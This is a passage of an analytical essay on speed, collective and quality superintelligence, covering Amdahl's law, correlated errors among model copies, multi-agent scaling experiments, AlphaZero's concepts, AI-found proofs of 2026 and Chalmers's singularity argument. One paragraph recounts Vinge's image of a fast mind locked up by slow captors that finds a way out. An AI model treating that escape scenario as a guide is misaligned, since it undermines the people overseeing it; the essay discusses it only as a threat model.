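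The figure of 10 bits a second is a round number for a wide range. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with speech in 17 languages at 39. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the figure of 10 as contested and puts the serial stage of human thought at tens of bits a second. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Sauerbrei found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

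By the same rough method, a model that writes 750 tokens a second produces about 3,000 bits a second, or roughly 300 times the human figure. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the human estimates count only the distinctions that change the outcome of a fixed task, made through an ordinary body. The ratio therefore doesn't show that the model thinks 300 times as fast. By this measure, a mathematician who thinks for three hours and then writes one decisive line has a rate close to zero. The human figure is a good measure of how slowly people can tell a machine what they want or check what it has done.

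A narrow communication channel may even have advantages. Genewein and colleagues report Neil Lawrence's argument that people build deep models of the world, and of one another, because they can exchange so little information. A machine that can exchange enormous files may never need to form compact ideas, and so may not learn to. AI models trained on human writing seem to learn many human abstractions, which is evidence against this, though perhaps not decisive.

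### Why a thousandfold speed-up may give only tenfold

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for physical events, such as a chemical reaction or a delivery. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, it takes 0.09 days, or a little over two hours, but the waiting still takes 10 days. The project now takes 10.09 days, which is only about 9.9 times as fast.

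This is an instance of Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used it in 1967 to show why adding processors to a computer brings limited gains. If a fraction p of the original time can go s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
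| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

In the 100-day project, the first tenfold speed-up saves 81 days, and going from ten times to a thousand times saves fewer than nine more. After that, the project's length depends almost entirely on the share of waiting, so a claim about "a thousand years of work in a day" is hard to assess without knowing what the work is. Pure mathematics might have a share of waiting close to the bottom row of the table, while testing whether a drug is safe over five years has a much larger share than the top row.

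Nakamura gives an example from programming, where one might expect little waiting. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, was looking for a fault in the software that runs an Intel graphics chip. The fix was one line long, but finding it took 24 experimental changes and 18 restarts of the machine. An AI added much of the diagnostic code. A model that wrote that code instantly would still have had to wait for the computer to restart.

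This kind of calculation is weak because p is not fixed. A mind with a subjective year to think between two restarts might need six restarts instead of eighteen. It could also simulate the machine, or run several tests side by side. But some facts can only be learned from the test itself, and Sandberg warns that fast decisions may be worse because they rest on so little data. Sensors have a similar problem. A camera that takes pictures a thousand times as often collects a thousandth as much light in each, so a very fast observer would see a dim and noisy world. The law is best read as a warning about projects as they are organised now, since a faster thinker would have strong reasons to reorganise them.

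The value of speed can also jump at a threshold. Sandberg's examples include cars, where 1990s computers were already fast enough to help plan a route because a human driver takes minutes to do it. But an airbag's control unit must decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, and a slower decision is worthless however good it is. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them. In finance, a firm that is slightly faster than every competitor can earn nearly all the profit. In such cases, a small speed advantage may matter more than an economy-wide average would suggest.

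### Vinge's dog

In *Technological Singularity*, a version of the essay for NASA's symposium, Vinge (1993) called a mind that is merely faster "weak superhumanity" and argued that it could still be dangerous. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's time, which is only minutes for the captors, the prisoner would surely find a way out.

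But Vinge thought the more important possibility was "strong superhumanity", a mind that differs from a human one in more than speed. He argued for the distinction by asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He didn't answer the question, but he clearly expected the answer to be no. However long it lived, a dog couldn't write down a partial result and come back to it, or put a general idea into words and check whether it holds.

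Speeding up a dog's mind wouldn't make it superior to a human one, but that doesn't show that human minds have a similar ceiling, because people can do things a dog can't. Mathematicians build on proofs that are centuries old, and they can check a proof line by line even when it is too long to hold in anyone's head. A human-level mind with good notes and a thousand years of uninterrupted work would probably make a lot of progress. Vinge doubted that it could go on forever, and wrote that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person", a point it would reach in about a day if it ran at a million times human speed.

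How much AI systems gain from extra time depends largely on whether they can accumulate what they work out. Current models are frozen after training, but they can keep notes, which gives them a large advantage over the dog. But if a model's notes run to millions of pages while its understanding never changes, more time may become less and less useful.

### Many copies

According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom defines collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Such a system would therefore have to outperform existing firms and scientific fields.

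Speed is usually more flexible than numbers. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, uses the example of looking up a fact. A person working ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one would. A group also has to divide the work and exchange messages. The notes suggest that a comparably fast single mind could do anything the group can, at least as well. Numbers are easier to buy, though. Nobody knows how to make a leading model run a million times faster, but a company with enough chips can run a million copies.

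Digital minds differ from people most in that they can be copied. Genewein and colleagues describe how an AI system's memory can be copied along with its code, so a new instance begins with everything the old one had learned. Bostrom observes that a human child starts out helpless and inherits none of its parents' knowledge. A company could, for example, train one instance as a specialist in Portuguese tax law, run ten thousand copies in the week before the filing deadline and then halt them without losing anything. It could also keep backups, or experiment on a copy by changing one part of it, which nobody could safely do to a living brain.

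Instances can also share experience. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that synchronise their databases every hour, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. Instances of the same model could even learn directly from one another's practice by averaging their gradient updates, the small adjustments that training makes to a model's numbers. But Bostrom notes that two minds must store knowledge in the same format before they can exchange it, and Genewein and colleagues caution that watching a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn to make good ones. A frozen model can keep these lessons only as notes until its developer trains a new version.

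Bostrom lists further advantages of computer hardware. People can hold only four or five items in working memory, and by one estimate an adult brain stores about a billion bits, less than a cheap smartphone. People also tire after a few hours and decline after a few decades. A machine could have vastly more memory and work without tiring, and its owner can enlarge it beyond the size of a skull. The brain may still have an advantage in energy use, since its analog processes may in principle be more efficient than digital ones.

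Amodei calls the combined result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines millions of instances of one model working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together. One million instances at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people who never slept. The phrase combines speed, numbers and quality, and calling the instances "geniuses" assumes quality, which is the hardest of the three to achieve. Because the instances are copies of one model, they would also have the same training and make the same mistakes.

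### The limit on identical copies

When people average many independent estimates, the errors tend to cancel. Copies of one model have learned from the same data, so their errors overlap. Suppose that N copies each estimate the same quantity, with no consistent bias, and that each estimate has error variance σ², the average of its squared error. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the N errors consists of N individual variances, each equal to σ², plus N(N − 1) terms for the pairs, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the error variance of the average:

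σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As N grows, the second term approaches zero and the first remains. With ρ = 0.3, ten copies have 37 percent of one copy's error variance, a hundred have about 31 percent, and no number of copies gets below 30 percent. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it never falls below about 55 percent of one copy's. A million such copies are only slightly more accurate than three independent advisers. The value 0.3 is only an illustration, and the true correlation will depend on the models and the question.

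The formula applies to copies that all answer the same question and then pool their answers. Copies that translate different chapters of a book produce more chapters, but have no answers to average. When someone can check the answers, as with a proof or a working program, one success among a million attempts is enough. Judgements that are hard to check are the worst case for a collective of copies, because agreement among a million copies would wrongly look like strong evidence.

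A developer can try to lower ρ by giving the copies different instructions or information, or by mixing models from different companies. Genewein and colleagues say that collective intelligence among people seems to depend mainly on working in parallel and on diversity from specialisation. They consider it an open research question whether copies of one language model with different instructions can achieve the same effect.

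Human science is the largest existing test of adding more minds, but people disagree about what it shows. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* compared several lists of major advances and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. There were vastly more scientists, but the total number of advances barely changed. The commenter blamed organisation, since researchers can read only so much and most results go unnoticed. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene, said each publishable experiment had to be far harder than the last.

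The lists are a weak measure, because the people who compile them can pay attention to only so many advances per decade, however many there are. Another reply in the discussion is that if extra scientists added nothing, returning to the staffing levels of the 1700s would not slow progress, which hardly anyone believes. More researchers do seem to bring more progress, but much less than proportionally. AI copies that shared what they read might avoid the attention problem, but the easy discoveries would still be gone.

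### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers have begun to test whether several AI agents do better than one. The most careful comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Each model worked either alone or in one of four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked work. In decentralised teams, the agents debated until they agreed. Hybrid teams had a coordinator but also allowed some direct discussion between agents. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total amount of computing.

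The table gives the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change with the best and worst kind of team.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| System administration and similar work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
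| Repairing reported software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Averaged across all tasks, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. The variation between tasks matters far more than the average, and the records of what the agents did explain much of it. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and couldn't cover each part in as much depth. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before it, so the work couldn't be usefully divided. A single agent that wanted to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone and made the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though both were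 visible at a glance, and only the third agent did anything useful.

Teams also spent a lot of effort talking. A single agent took about 7 turns of reasoning on average, a centralised team about 28 and a hybrid team 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows as roughly the 1.7th power of team size. It predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. When they varied team size from one to nine agents, Google's smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller team size when its agents debated, and it gained little beyond five agents when they had a coordinator.

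Bostrom expected a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, to avoid the coordination problems of human organisations. The experiments support only part of this. A shared goal removes office politics, but the agents still misread messages or clashed over who should do what, even though most of the teams consisted of copies of one model. The rate of such failures was 1.8 percent in centralised teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid ones. Mixing models did not help much either. In a small test on the website tasks, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the strong model, and mixed teams that debated gained two points.

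Some of the paper's headline findings are weaker than they seem. The paper reports that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, but on the office tasks one kind of team improved on a single-agent baseline of 63 percent. When Kim and colleagues applied a stricter statistical test, the evidence for this effect weakened to what they call a directional pattern. The paper also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17 times, but this figure measures extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the agents' records. Measured by failed tasks, the different kinds of team raised errors by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The software and system administration results are based on just 20 tasks each.

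*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* cites earlier results on short, self-contained programming problems, where five agents reached 89 percent and adding agents kept helping because voting could correct individual mistakes. On software projects, however, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which gains levelled off or reversed as the number of agents grew. The explanations given are repeated work, too little diversity and coordination overhead. The title refers to a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

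The fixed budget is the feature of Kim and colleagues' design that matters most for collective superintelligence. Each trial allowed an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning, about 3,600 words, which a team had to share. This fairly tests whether to split a small budget among several agents, but a developer trying to build a collective superintelligence would give each new agent its own budget, and today's agents work for hours. The strongest models in the study, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old. The agents communicated only in ordinary text, and Kim and colleagues suggest that models able to exchange their internal states directly might scale differently.

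Genewein and colleagues think it is hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. This seems right for work that can be split into independent parts, such as searching the Linux kernel for security flaws, and AI systems already do some of that work at a scale no human team could match. It is much less certain for work in which each step depends on the one before, because adding agents may hinder such work even though faster agents would help. Kim and colleagues tested groups of at most nine agents, so it remains unclear whether much larger groups would develop useful specialisation by themselves or spend most of their effort communicating.

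## Superintelligence through better thinking

Bostrom's remaining form, quality superintelligence, is a system at least as fast as a human mind that thinks far better, so that it can do what humans cannot do in practice. A faster mind, or a larger group of minds, may not think any better than before. Quality superintelligence is probably what most people picture when they hear the word "superintelligence", but it is also the hardest form to measure. It is clear what it means for a mind to run ten times as fast, but as *Superintelligence 5* points out, it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of thinking by ten.

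### Bostrom's two analogies

Bostrom explains the idea with two comparisons, the first between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees are quick and observant, but they have no complex language and cannot do algebra. Speeding them up or increasing their numbers would not obviously change that, and Vinge made the same point with his question about the dog. If the difference between two fairly similar brains lets one species understand whole subjects that the other cannot, a mind built quite differently might understand subjects that humans cannot. The comparison makes such a gap conceivable but does not show that it exists.

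The second comparison is between people who have a particular cognitive ability and people who lack it. People with congenital amusia, for example, function normally in most other ways but cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, even after hearing it a thousand times. There may be other abilities that no human has, and a mind with one of them would find some things obvious that people miss entirely. It might take in the structure of a million-line program at a glance, as people do a face.

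This comparison is more useful than the one with animals, because the two groups are otherwise so alike. It also shows that the line can be blurred. Someone who cannot recognise faces may still identify a friend by voice, hair or walk, though more slowly and less accurately. Likewise, a programmer can work through a million lines of code file by file.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom calls the tasks that a mind can carry out by itself its direct reach. Its indirect reach also includes whatever it could do by first building another kind of mind. A speed superintelligence with ordinary human judgement might fail at a problem that needs a new way of thinking, but it could spend ten thousand subjective years designing a better mind and then give that mind the problem. Bostrom holds that speed, collective and quality superintelligence differ in direct reach but ultimately have the same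 indirect reach, because each could lead to the others.

This is true only if each form can build the others. If Vinge was right that a mind of fixed capacity eventually starts repeating itself, a fast human-level mind might never build the other two. If the argument does work, it also applies to humans, who would share the indirect reach of any form they eventually built. By that standard, a first-year student who can telephone a professor has the professor's indirect reach in physics, so direct reach is the better measure of how well a mind thinks.

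### Unlimited time, paper and patience

One way to separate better thinking from faster thinking is to ask whether a human with unlimited time, paper and patience could reach the same result. If this test is taken literally, nothing a computer produces could count as better thinking. Turing based his 1936 definition of computation on a clerk who follows written rules with a pencil, so a patient enough person can carry out by hand anything that a digital computer does, including running a language model. If the model needs ten billion multiplications for each word, and each multiplication takes ten seconds on paper, the clerk will need about 3,000 years per word.

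In mathematics, a patient human could find proofs even without the model, by writing out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each one is a valid proof. Any theorem that has a proof would turn up eventually. But a five-page paper has perhaps 15,000 characters, and with fifty symbols to choose from there are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy examples, including chess, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently, with better guesses about where to look. A mind that finds the proof after trying a thousand ideas has both searched and thought well, so the difference between "better thinking" and "wider search" is often a matter of degree.

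Two easier questions are whether human specialists could have found a result within a few careers of work, and whether they could follow it once they were shown it.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people could always follow the result, because humans are "universal explainers". He thinks a mind that can grasp explanations at all can grasp any explanation, given enough time and memory. He draws on computing, where simple machines do only what their builders designed them for, but any computer past a fairly low threshold can run every program that other computers can. Beyond that threshold, computers differ only in speed and memory. If minds have a similar threshold and humans have crossed it, there is no higher kind of mind. An AI could know more and think faster, but people could in principle close both gaps with better tools.

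*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a critique of Deutsch, argues that two universal computers can be very unequal in practice. With enough added storage, a home computer from the 1980s could run a modern weather forecast, but it would finish long after the weather it was predicting. People also have limited memory and attention, and some explanations may be too large for them. Deutsch answers that people could augment their brains. The critique objects that this changes the subject, because a person altered so radically would have a different kind of intelligence. The objection is fair if the claim is about people as they are now, but it leaves open what an augmented person could understand.

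Differences among people are also a problem for the idea of a threshold. Newborn babies can't explain anything, and many adults never learn calculus despite years of lessons. Deutsch attributes differences between people to what they have learned rather than to their intelligence. A skeptic can ask where in the human range universality begins, and why there couldn't be another such threshold above that range.

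A thought experiment tests the analogy with computers more directly. An alien gives someone a book of rules for moving symbols around on paper. After decades of following the rules, the person produces a blueprint for a working fusion reactor without understanding any of the physics. The philosopher John Searle used a similar case in 1980 to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his version, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions. Even if Searle was wrong about machines, a person who can execute any program won't necessarily understand what it does.

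Deutsch could reply that the person wasn't trying to understand, and that with more time they could study the rules, notice patterns and work out why the reactor runs. That may be true, but it assumes that the rules have an explanation much shorter than the rules themselves, and that a person can understand it one piece at a time. Much of physics has turned out to have such explanations, but a neural network with a hundred billion parameters may not.

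The philosophers Colin McGinn and Jerry Fodor argued that human understanding has built-in limits. McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a subject if it can never form the concepts that the subject requires. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to quantum theory, and McGinn proposed that the human mind is closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. Fodor argued more generally that any mind with a definite structure can entertain some hypotheses and not others. Both treat the human mind as a biological organ, and since every other animal's mind has limits, it would be surprising if the human one had none.

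It would be less surprising if a single ability, such as language, made all the rest possible. Physicists calculate with four-dimensional space and agree on the answers, although nobody can picture it. It is also very hard to establish that a problem is beyond human minds, because to humans it looks just like one that is merely difficult. Even a long record of failure is weak evidence that a problem is beyond us. Specialists worked for decades on the invariant subspace problem in mathematics, and in December 2026 the answer turned out to fit on five pages.

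### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can follow superhuman thinking. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game only by playing against itself. They name three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, a new way of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. Early chess engines got their strength from raw computing power, but the experiment was about the other two sources.

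AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal state, and looked for directions that could explain why AlphaZero chose one plan over another. They kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it from examples and AlphaZero's games captured it better than human games did. They had some reason to expect new concepts, because at one layer of the network the internal states for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games, although the positions were about equally varied.

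The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and tried new ones on the same concepts. The share of answers that matched AlphaZero's rose from 0 to 42 percent for one player, 33 to 58 for another, 25 to 42 for a third and 38 to 44 for the last. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance. The advance weakened the opponent's king, so that in one continuation AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, and called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing it.

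The numbers are very small. Three players had 12 puzzles at each stage and the fourth had 16, so the gains come to five, three, two and one extra correct answers. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's help, and the last set of puzzles may have been easier for some players. But the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else, which counted as wrong, so the scores may understate what they learned.

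Schut and colleagues' results support the claim that some superhuman chess consists of ideas that people can learn. Many of these ideas combine familiar principles in ways that break the usual rules of thumb. That seems closer to better thinking than to mere calculation, although AlphaZero needed a great deal of calculation to arrive at them. The experiment doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", because the researchers had already discarded the concepts that another program could not learn from examples, and so were unlikely to find one that nobody could teach.

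### The proofs of 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its easiest version. The number of primes up to n never differs by much more than √n from the number expected if each integer x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), independently of the others. Up to a million, the expected number is about 78,630, and the true number is 78,498.

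Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as a readable paper. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Yates recounts that by the next day the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it (*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein describes a separate check on university computers, which included a second, independently written proof checker and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

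Much about the proof suggests that Claude had breadth and stamina. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), a digest of reactions, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people could keep all of that in mind at once. Claude also had months of expert guidance from Alpöge, which Quanta Magazine, as cited by Torres, contrasts with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge supplied the starting point, a pair of ideas that had worked together in a much simpler setting. But by his account Claude then went far beyond that, and some of its suggestions were astonishing to an expert. The proof seems to have needed good ideas as well as a vast number of steps.

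People can't follow the proof yet. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it would run to about 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical language, and that Alpöge's original figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. Alpöge has guessed that most of the length is unnecessary, and a shortened version was available for checking within days. If the argument can be divided into parts that people can learn, the proof will have been slow to read but won't be evidence of a limit on human thought.

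It is also unclear whether people could have found a proof without AI. On the day of the announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written entirely without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been examining it for months. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. If Masullo can repair it, then people could have found a proof without AI, 167 years after the hypothesis was posed. If he cannot, that shows very little, because someone else might have succeeded later.

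The invariant subspace problem is a very different case. When a globe turns, its axis stays where it is, and the plane of the equator turns within itself. Mathematicians call such a line or plane an invariant subspace. The question was whether every bounded linear operator, a fairly well-behaved kind of transformation, leaves some smaller subspace invariant when it acts on a Hilbert space, a version of ordinary space with infinitely many dimensions. On December 2, Anthropic released a proof that the answer is no. According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), an internal Claude model produced an operator with no such subspace, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Three proof checkers accepted the formal version. Antipov's headline, *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5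 pages against a century of research", 2026), drew attention to the proof's length.

The argument is five pages long, and specialists can follow it. It also looks much more like insight than the Riemann proof does, because a person could have written it and for decades nobody did. Some caution is warranted, because mathematicians had already found counterexamples in Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles, so the model had a precedent. A short paper also doesn't show how many failed constructions came before it. But human specialists had the same precedent and far more time. If one of them had found the construction, colleagues would have called it a brilliant idea, and it is hard to see why a machine should be judged differently.

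Both results come from a field where a computer can check the answer. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That covers a lot, including much of programming. But a model cannot practise peace negotiations the way it can practise proofs, by making a million attempts and learning from the ones that succeed.

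### Creativity and the Einstein test

Genewein and colleagues approach the quality of thinking through creativity, using a scheme by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. She held that a creative product is new, surprising and valuable, and distinguished three levels of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing framework, such as a new piece in an established musical style. Transformative creativity produces a new framework, such as quantum theory or Cubism.

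In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised expert commentators, and Lee called it creative and beautiful. Genewein and colleagues class the move as exploratory because it was a discovery within the rules of Go. They say that AI's new theorems and protein structures arguably also belong mostly to the lower two levels. Yates suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37". The comparison may be more exact than Yates intended, because the proof answers a question Riemann posed and is a discovery within number theory as people had built it. The proof might also contain a new concept that will reorganise the field, but nobody can judge that until people understand it.

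In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing an AI system for transformative creativity by giving it only the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. Hassabis said that AI systems clearly could not do this at the time. An advantage of the test is that physicists already know the right answer and how valuable it was. The test would be difficult to run, because developers would have to train a capable model on a much smaller body of text that contains no trace of later physics.

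The test is a strange threshold for superintelligence, though passing it would be a remarkable achievement. Einstein came up with general relativity with help on the geometry from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, and almost no other physicist of the time came close. A system that passed would only have equalled the best human thinker on that problem, and one that failed might still think better than nearly everybody. General relativity also shows how Boden's levels overlap, because Einstein transformed physics partly by combining it with a geometry that Riemann had introduced in 1854.

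### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a reason why AI might not get past the lower levels. Current models learn mainly from material in which people have already turned the world into concepts, such as force and cause. Lerchner argues that computation can rearrange these concepts but cannot discover new basic ones without an agent that experiences the world and connects it to symbols. If this "abstraction barrier" exists, individual AI systems might level off near human ability, and any superiority would come from their speed, memory and number. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus or electromagnetism.

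No single person from before Newton would have managed it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries to get from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's, with many new instruments and experiments along the way. A fair comparison would either give the model those things too or measure it against what one scholar could have done alone in a library.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) stresses that Lerchner's argument was mainly directed against the claim that language models or AGI could be conscious. Drawing a conclusion about ability from one about consciousness is doubtful, because a system might have no experiences at all and still sort raw data into new categories that improve its predictions.

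*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) raises a version of the worry that doesn't depend on Lerchner's premises. It argues that combining concepts, however cleverly, requires the concepts to exist already, whereas truly open-ended intelligence must also invent them. In mathematics, combining and inventing are hard to separate, because people usually define new concepts in terms of old ones. AlphaZero is also a partial counterexample. People gave it the rules of chess but no strategy, and it developed ideas that grandmasters then had to learn.

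But AlphaZero got instant feedback from every game. Genewein and colleagues point out that researchers have to test a new concept in physics or biology against reality, which takes as long as the experiment does. They suggest that AI systems may need to learn by interacting with the physical world to get past the barrier. Any such barrier would probably be lowest in mathematics, where new definitions don't have to be tested in a laboratory, so the successes of 2026 are only weak evidence of how well AI will form new concepts in other fields.

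### Is it only better equipment?

Some critics accept that machines will outperform people at most things but attribute this entirely to equipment. They argue that more speed, memory and copies let a machine do what people already do on a larger scale, much as a crane lifts more than a person can but is still lifting. In their view, nobody has described a mental operation that would be new in kind. They also argue that a result no one could ever explain to a human would not be a sign of higher intelligence, because real understanding can always be communicated.

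The Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with this last claim. It was correct, and computers had confirmed it, before anyone could explain it to anyone else. It would still be a proof even if no human could ever understand it. Nobody can describe a new mental operation, but that gives the claim little support, since a person with lifelong amusia would also have trouble describing what it is like to recognise a tune.

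Better equipment can also change what a mind can understand. Writing things down makes up for a small working memory when an argument can be split into small steps, but some arguments may require holding fifty facts in mind at once to see how they fit together. Human brains may differ from chimpanzee brains mainly in size and wiring. If so, and if size and wiring count as equipment, then better equipment was enough for humans to develop algebra.

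The critics are right that most of the advantages people cite for future AI come from speed, memory and copying, and that claims about thoughts no human could ever have go well beyond the evidence. In practice, the distinction may matter less than either side supposes, because a company that cannot predict its competitor's next move is still at a disadvantage even if its directors could have understood the plan after a thousand years of study.

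## Whether general intelligence leads to superintelligence

Vinge claimed in one parenthetical sentence that people who can build a machine as capable as themselves will soon build a more capable one. Seventeen years later, in *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned this into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. Critics since then have often accepted that machines could pass the human level, and most of the serious disagreement has been about whether they would keep improving quickly afterward.

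### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, which is roughly AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
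3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a legal ban or a lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a gap of thirty years between general AI and superintelligence would fit the argument.

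Chalmers supports the first premise in two ways. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight ought to do it faster. In 2010 Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it better than even odds before 2100. Many older critics of AI attacked this premise, and recent progress has strengthened it more than the others.

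The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning can be extended with a better learning algorithm or more training. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so the premise that AI will lead to AI+ looks stronger now than it did in 2010, when emulation was a serious candidate for the first human-level AI.

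The argument for the step to AI++ is a more complete version of Good's. Suppose that people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves. If it can design a successor that is better by a similar proportion, and each successor can do the same, a long enough chain ends in superintelligence. Chalmers calls the assumption behind this the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation improves by 10 percent, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he needs the thesis to hold only between human level and superintelligence.

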